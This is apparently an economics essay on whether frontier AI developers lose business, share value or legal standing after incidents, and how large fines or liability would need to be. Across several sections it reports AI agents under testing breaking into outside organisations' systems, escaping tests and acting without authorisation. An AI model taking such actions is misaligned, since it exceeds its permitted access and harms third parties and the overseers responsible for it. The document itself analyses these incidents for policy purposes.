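Alphabet is the only company in the table with published share-price reactions to an intrusion. *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* (Asianet Newsable) reports that the news came out on Friday 18 September 2026, after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted Google. The shares were up 0.25% in after-hours trading. *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved* (Holloway, 2026) also reported no reaction, but it appeared the next day, a Saturday, before there had been a full day of trading after the news.

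The testing company told Google about the intrusions at the end of July, but Google did not disclose them publicly until the newspaper asked in September. Google said that disclosure had been unnecessary because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. It had informed the three companies and the US authorities. If customers treat harm to outsiders as evidence about a company's honesty, the weeks of public silence should have damaged Google's reputation further, but investors apparently did not expect customers to care.

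However, the harm was small. A model that leaves a system as soon as it detects its mistake does far less damage than a company that poisons a town's drinking water. Investors might have reacted differently if the model had stolen medical records. They had also heard about similar intrusions at three other developers by then, so the share price already reflected part of the news.

The finanzen.net article also reported that Google had to pay a fine of more than €400 million for breaking European privacy rules, so any estimate of how the intrusions affected the share price would have to separate out the effect of the fine. The fine should have lowered the price, if anything, but it was only about 0.01% of the value of a company worth, say, $4 trillion, which is far too small to see in a day's trading.

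A full event study would also have to choose a benchmark. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, warn that news about one AI company often moves the shares of others. In February 2026, Anthropic released a tool for legal work, and shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. If news of an intrusion makes investors expect stricter rules for every developer, the technology index will fall too. Suppose Alphabet's shares fall 1% and the index falls 0.8% for this reason. With a β of 1, the estimated abnormal return is −0.2%, although the news lowered Alphabet's shares by 1%.

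A model release in the same week as a scandal could also hide a share-price fall of about 1%, roughly the average loss after an environmental violation. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined major releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over the following five trading days, the shares that usually rise most with AI news beat those that usually rise least by 1.7%. After standard adjustments, the difference was 0.9%, significant only at the 10% level.

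Chinchankar's thesis cites a claim that large fines almost never lower a company's share price around the day they are announced, which may mean that investors expected the fine. In the AI cases, investors may also have expected more incidents of this kind. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that share prices fall less after an AI incident if the company had already warned of that type of risk. As more companies list AI among their risks, researchers will learn less about the total cost of an incident from the share price reaction on the day.

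### OpenAI's revenue after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI seems to have suffered no visible commercial damage from the worst incident of the summer. In mid-August, press reports put its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) at over $40 billion. In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at almost $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that month that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

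These figures are uncertain. OpenAI has not confirmed the higher one, and the two reports may define revenue differently. The $1.4 trillion is what OpenAI was asking for, and investors may not accept it. But even if the true growth was half as fast, it would be hard to argue that customers left in large numbers.

The penalty may still not have been zero, because growth this fast could hide a loss. If revenue did grow by 75% in about seven weeks, it grew by about 8% a week. A loss as large as the 4.2% fall in fuel-card sales at BP stations would have set OpenAI back by about half a week. The loss that Christensen and colleagues found after the most visible scandals, about 0.45% of a year's sales, would be $180 million on $40 billion, too small to notice in numbers that the press rounds to billions.

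OpenAI also began to release a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Customers who disliked the breach may have bought more anyway, because the model was more useful to them. The revenue lost to the breach is the difference between what OpenAI earned and what it would have earned from the same model without the breach, and nobody knows the second number.

It's hard to tell from a private company's valuation how much a failure cost it. Investors set the valuation once every few months, so any change reflects everything that has happened since the last round.

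Rival developers would normally provide a comparison, but the main ones had intrusions too. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the same security firm, Irregular, was involved in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Customers therefore had few frontier models to choose from whose developers had avoided such an incident, and steady sales may show only that the alternatives seemed no better. Irregular's involvement at all four companies also makes it easier to blame the contractor and associate the harm less with any developer.

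Some business customers may even have been impressed. An agent that breaks into a well-defended company's systems is frightening, but the break-in is also evidence that the agent can do difficult work, and a buyer who plans to control it tightly might see that as a reason to buy. This is speculation, but it fits the general pattern in share prices, where investors reward signs of capability.

### Boycotts and lost contracts

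A boycott of an AI company could reduce its sales without showing up in any of these figures, because revenue from new customers could hide the loss. To detect one, a researcher would need to know who cancelled and why. Many subscriptions also belong to employers. A worker who disapproves of a developer can stop using its chatbot, but the developer still gets paid until the employer cancels.

Government customers may be more responsive to harm done to outsiders. Chinchankar mentions that the British government stopped contracts with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, after reports about its poor privacy practices. The strict counterparty theory would not predict this loss, because the people whose data are at stake have no contract with Palantir. But voters can complain to a government about its suppliers much more effectively than they can to a private firm.

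Companies also change their behaviour after incidents even when they don't lose customers. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and that Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. They attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. OpenAI also lost time when it paused training after its own incidents, but it chose to pause, so the delays don't count as lost business.

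### Did harm to users cost more?

According to the counterparty theory, the lawsuits over self-harm and the deleted data should have hurt sales more than the intrusions did. The available figures don't show that. OpenAI's reported revenue grew through both the lawsuits over users' deaths and the breach of Hugging Face, so we can't tell from it which drove away more customers.

A company might lose little even when its chatbot harms users. Most adults who use a chatbot probably don't believe it could drive them to self-harm, so the news doesn't change their estimate of their own risk. Parents may react more strongly, but they can keep a child off the chatbot and still pay for it at work. The lawsuits describe a large harm to a few users, but in terms of the earlier model, most other users see a small *h*.

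Deleted data should be a better test, because any business that uses the tool can imagine losing its own files. But a business can protect itself by keeping backups and limiting what the tool may change, which is easier than giving up a tool that saves its programmers hours each week. If these companies lost few customers, that would not refute the theory, because customers could avoid most of the risk without leaving.

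Song and colleagues' ranking is better evidence that harm to users costs more, because it compares many failures at listed companies. Alphabet's loss of over $100 billion is also consistent with this, if investors thought weak technology would drive users away. So there is some evidence that frontier developers lose business over a bad product, but almost none on whether they lose it over a dangerous one.

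The costliest AI incident for a developer may be one that harmed someone who wasn't a customer. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian, and an account given to regulators left out the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the case as an example of how physical harm combined with a regulatory shutdown can end a company's market position. This could happen even if passengers still trusted Cruise, because the authorities had taken its taxis off the road.

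The same paper compares this with Boeing, whose customers' passengers died in crashes of its 737 MAX. The 737's share of combined 737 and Airbus A320 family deliveries fell from 48% in 2018 to 9% in 2020. Regulators grounded the MAX too, so the initial fall doesn't measure distrust. But deliveries resumed in December 2020, and by 2024 the 737's share had recovered only to 31%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect production problems, and some may reflect distrust among airlines and passengers, who had a direct interest in whether the aircraft was safe.

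## What the finding implies for AI developers' incentives

If frontier developers are in the same position as Cruise, they have little to fear from their customers after a disaster, so any deterrent has to come from elsewhere.

### Which AI harms a customer could escape

The common claim that the gravest risks of AI fall on people who are not customers is only partly right, and the exposure model is a better way to sort the harms.

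| Harm | Who suffers | What a customer escapes by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty output | The user | Nearly all of it, if a rival's model is better |
| Self-harm, deleted files | A minority of users | Most of it, though most users think their own risk is small |
| Intrusion into other organisations' systems | Outsiders | Little, unless her own AI agent might do it |
| Help with building weapons | Anyone the attack reaches | Almost nothing |
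| Loss of human control over AI | Possibly everyone | Almost nothing |

An engineered pandemic would kill subscribers and non-subscribers alike, so the victims of the last two harms would include many customers. But cancelling a subscription would hardly protect them. Suppose a subscriber thinks her developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills her, and she values her life at $10 million. Her expected loss is $10,000 a year, far more than a typical subscription costs. If the risk is proportional to the developer's revenue and she is one of a million customers who pay the same amount, cancelling lowers her expected loss by one cent a year. If she moves to an equally dangerous rival, her expected loss stays the same.

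Very large customers have more influence. Anthropic relies on a small number of them, including SpaceX and Microsoft, for much of its revenue, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If a customer that provides a tenth of a developer's income left, the developer's work might slow noticeably. But SpaceX and Microsoft also develop AI, so they seem unlikely to leave a supplier because frontier AI is dangerous in general.

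For harms like these, the counterparty theory predicts almost no loss of trade before the harm occurs, even though customers are among the potential victims. No event study has covered a comparable disaster, so the prediction rests on the theory and weaker analogies such as oil spills. Moral concern could add to the loss. If customers reacted to each dollar of harm a hundredth as strongly as BP's customers seem to have, a disaster that did $10 trillion of damage would cost the developer about $1 billion in trade.

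### How large a fine would have to be

If the reputational penalty is close to zero, the law has to provide nearly all of the deterrence. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield discuss market forces, liability law and regulation as reasons for a company to be careful, but argue that competition may still push companies to spend too little on safety.

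Armour and colleagues argue from their British results that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties than for harm to customers or investors. Their examples of third-party harm are tax evasion and environmental crime, although none of the cases they studied involved pollution. They also cite the enormous fines that banks later paid for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, as a sign that regulators had seen the need for larger penalties. LIBOR is an awkward example because some of the people who lost money were the banks' own clients.

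Firms that wronged customers or investors lost an average of 2.62% of their market value in total, while firms that harmed outsiders paid fines averaging 0.19%. If harming outsiders loses a firm no business, a regulator would have to fine it the full 2.62%, about 14 times what firms paid, to impose the same loss.

The multiple of 14 is very uncertain. The data can't rule out that firms lost business worth up to 1.8% of their value after harming outsiders. In that case a fine of about 0.8% of their value would be enough, only four times what they paid. Since published studies tend to exaggerate large losses, the true loss from harming customers may be smaller too.

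The chance of getting caught pushes the other way. Let *T* be the total loss in a customer case, and let *π*<sub>c</sub> and *π*<sub>o</sub> be the chances that a customer offence and an offence against outsiders come to light. The fine that makes the two equally costly in advance is

$$F = \frac{\pi_c}{\pi_o}\,T$$

If 80% of offences against customers come to light and only 40% of other offences do, the fine doubles to 5.2% of market value. Such a gap is plausible for AI, because customers notice when a chatbot gives them wrong answers, but an organisation may never learn that a model under test entered its systems. Anthropic's own staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that the company's models had broken into three organisations, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

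Larger fines also give a developer a reason not to review its test runs, or to keep quiet about what it finds. A regulator can reduce this problem by fining concealment more heavily than the intrusion. It can also put inspectors inside the company, which raises *π*<sub>o</sub>, so a smaller fine can have the same effect.

Gary Becker's rule, which divides the harm by the chance of punishment, is a better guide to fining a frontier developer than the British percentage. If an intrusion costs its victims $20 million and such incidents come to light half the time, a fine of $40 million is enough. The British figure of 2.62% would give a much larger fine. Anthropic, which has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, had a market value of roughly $1.63 trillion on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Its fine would be about $43 billion, far too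 much for an intrusion that did little damage.

### When the damage exceeds what the company is worth

Becker's rule stops working once the harm is larger than anything the company could pay. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss from a disaster is

$$p \times \min(D, V)$$

where *p* is its probability, *D* the damage and *V* the company's market value. Suppose a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. It is worth $10 billion a year to the world. To the shareholders of a company worth $1.63 trillion it is worth at most $1.63 billion, even if they expect the courts to take everything. A developer that cared only about its shareholders would reject the safeguard at a price of $2 billion. A start-up worth $50 billion would reject it at anything above $50 million.

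Victims could collect much less than $1.63 trillion, because most of a young company's market value consists of profits it has yet to earn. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It expected about $79 billion more from its share sale, which would bring the total to about 2% of $10 trillion. The company had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so its suppliers would compete with the victims for the money.

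If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue the developer. The blogger thezvi compared Anthropic's shares with its bonds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and remarked that both would perform identically in that case. An investor choosing between them therefore has no reason to think about that outcome, and neither price can include a penalty for it.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, so Weil argues that they should collect them earlier, in smaller cases caused by the same carelessness. When a system does limited harm in a way that could easily have ended much worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. He also argues for strict liability, under which victims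 don't have to prove negligence, and for compulsory insurance.

Suppose a careless developer causes one $10 trillion disaster for every thousand near misses, such as serious intrusions. If victims of the disaster could collect $0.2 trillion, the remaining $9.8 trillion divided among the near misses comes to $9.8 billion each. A developer that expected to pay that much for near misses would take great care to prevent them.

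But the award depends almost entirely on the ratio of near misses to disasters, which nobody knows. If one near miss in a hundred leads to disaster, the award for each should be $98 billion, and if one in 100,000 does, it should be $98 million. American courts also restrict punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that awards of ten or more times the victim's actual losses would seldom be constitutional. If an intrusion cost its victim $50 million, nine times the losses would be $450 million, less than a twentieth of the $9.8 billion. A court could perhaps justify more by pointing to the harm that might have happened, but a developer would certainly appeal.

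Heavy liability also faces a principled objection. The essay *where we are headed part ii*, in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the United States has eliminated or severely limited companies' liability for what others do with the foundational technologies they provide. Few people would want an electricity supplier to pay for every crime committed using its electricity. If courts treated AI the same way, a developer would pay little when a customer used its model to build a weapon.

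According to the same essay, such companies can still face liability for their own misconduct or irresponsibility. If an AI agent escapes a test and breaks into another company, that is much closer to the developer's own conduct than to a customer's misuse. Liability may therefore work best for intrusions and worst for weapons, where the possible damage is far larger.

### What current law can take

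Under its AI Act, the EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California and New York set much lower limits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The following table applies these limits to Anthropic.

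| Penalty | Amount | Share of market value |
|---|---|---|
| A fine matching the British customer cases | $43bn | 2.62% |
| EU maximum, on twelve months' revenue to September 2026 | $1.05bn | 0.06% |
| EU maximum, on 2025 revenue | $138m | 0.008% |
| New York, repeated violation | $3m | 0.0002% |
| California, one violation | $1m | 0.00006% |

The EU bases its maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year, so the maximum lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue. Anthropic earned $4.6 billion in 2025 and about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Its maximum fine in 2026 is therefore about an eighth of what it would be if based on those twelve months. California's $1 million penalty equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

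Under Becker's rule, the EU's maximum penalty is still adequate for ordinary incidents. If half of them are discovered, a maximum of $1.05 billion can deter harm of up to about $525 million, which probably covers every known AI intrusion. California's maximum can deter harm of only $500,000. Neither penalty is nearly large enough to deter a disaster that kills thousands of people.

These laws mostly punish a company for breaking rules about testing, publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, whether or not anyone was hurt. A regulator can therefore act before a disaster, which a court awarding damages usually can't. In September 2026 several leading developers signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so breaking it carries no fine.

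Developers can face private lawsuits on top of these fines. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* concludes that AI is not free from liability under existing American law. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a suit in which a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. The suit will be hard to win because the groups are suing before a catastrophe has happened, and American courts normally require an actual or imminent injury.

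### Counterparties who might react anyway

Business customers may care about a developer's harm to outsiders for selfish reasons, though the pessimistic argument assumes that nobody who deals with the developer cares. If a developer's agent escaped a test and broke into a stranger's systems, a bank that runs the same agent on its own network could reasonably ask what it might do there. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns its models might gain access to third parties' systems against a user's wishes. If the bank's agent did that, the victim might sue the bank.

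Because the bank could be held liable, harm to an outsider is also a risk to the bank, and one it can avoid by choosing another supplier. Suppose the news raises the bank's estimate of the annual chance of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points, and the accident would cost it $20 million. Its expected annual loss rises by $20,000, which justifies asking for a 2% discount on a $1 million contract. The bank could also demand that the developer cover any damages. Laws that make companies responsible for what their AI agents do would strengthen this effect by giving every customer a reason to choose the safest supplier. But the bank would have no grounds for a discount if every leading developer had had a similar incident.

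Such a reaction is hard to spot in Anthropic's accounts. Its revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The nine-month total implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, so quarterly growth slowed from about 145% to 47% in the third quarter, when Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions. thezvi attributes the slowdown to weaker models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and mentions claims that summer demand is lower. Distrust over the intrusions seems an unlikely cause, because OpenAI's reported revenue jumped in the same period despite a worse intrusion.

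Employees have a more direct reason to object because they help build the systems. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its share sale. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee, so losing even a few dozen could be expensive if they were hard to replace. But some of the researchers left because they thought the whole industry was moving too fast. If people with these concerns leave, the remaining staff may put less pressure on the company.

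Insurers could act as private regulators by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them, but this may not work for catastrophes. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that covers only the first $1 billion of damage will set its price by the chance of losing that $1 billion, and has no reason to care whether the total is $2 billion or $10 trillion. Insurance can make ordinary accidents less frequent, but it has the same limit as a court, which can't make a company pay more than its assets.

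Industry-wide regulation is probably the largest commercial threat after a disaster. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping rules that would hurt Anthropic's own business. Volkswagen's scandal similarly hurt BMW.

A threat that every developer shares gives each one only a weak incentive to reduce it. Suppose there are five equally risky developers, a 1% chance each year that one of them causes a disaster, and a cost of $200 billion to each from the rules that would follow. Each developer's expected loss is $2 billion a year. A developer that makes its own systems perfectly safe removes a fifth of the risk, which saves it $400 million a year and saves its four rivals a total of $1.6 billion. To avoid the rules, it would spend at most $400 million a year on making its systems safe, although doing so is worth $2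 billion a year to the five together. Askell and her co-authors described this kind of collective action problem, which gives developers a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone.

### A customer that punished a refusal

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, so they can penalize a developer by refusing to buy from it. The largest known government sanction against an AI developer followed a company's refusal to allow certain uses of its models, rather than a finding that it had endangered the public. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include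 human extinction*).

Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a district court ruled that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic tells investors that, however the litigation ends, the dispute could significantly harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or give up purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Worse terms like these make up a reputational penalty, and here they would follow from the company's refusal to allow uses it thought dangerous. An event study that sorted cases by victim would have no category for this one.

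Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the sanction, but a smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warned more broadly in the same prospectus that taking positions on sensitive issues, or failing to, could provoke customers, governments and employees. Counterparties can punish a company for being careful as easily as for being careless, depending on what they want.

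### Why developers paused

Developers did change their conduct in 2026, even though it delayed their own work. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into other organisations' systems, and in late September it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If developers responded only to competition and the lack of penalties, we would not expect these decisions.

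The reasons the companies gave fit the counterparty theory better than they may seem to. KTVU reports that OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Researchers are counterparties, and a model that does things its user hasn't authorised is a defective product that would harm business customers first. OpenAI might therefore have made the same decision even if it didn't consider harm to outsiders.

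Anthropic's delay has a similar mixture of motives. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted it and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Part of the time would go to protecting the model's weights, its learned numbers. A thief who copied them could misuse the model against the public, but would also have taken Anthropic's most valuable asset. The rest would go to alignment, which includes how well the model follows its user's instructions, and customers pay for that.

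Other parts of the response are harder to explain by sales. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, about 2% of its workforce. Expected regulation could explain some of this, and so could criticism from the AI safety community, where Anthropic has found many of its supporters. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei may also believe what he says. He and his co-founders jointly control the company through a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes, so public shareholders couldn't have forced him to keep to the old schedule, and a falling share price wouldn't force the founders to be more careful.

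Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened that Monday. This doesn't show that the market rewards caution, because the shares had already been recovering before the announcement, from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to $91.88 at the previous close. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* lists other good news, including likely purchases by index funds and a rebound in AI shares. An event study couldn't separate these causes, because the company had been listed for only six trading days, too few to estimate its normal return. At most, the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost much.

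Anthropic seems willing to slow down on its own, but by less than Amodei wants for the whole industry. He wants the law to require testing and to block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. He also suggests that all developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. Thezvi had read the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, but the six-week delay shows that this was slightly too pessimistic.

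Under the trial, a rival that doesn't wait gains two weeks on Anthropic with each new model. It would gain up to three months if Anthropic adopted the full period alone. Established companies sometimes favour rules because new competitors find them harder to meet, and that may be part of why Anthropic wants a law. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also ask for one, because its customers and investors wouldn't make its rivals wait.
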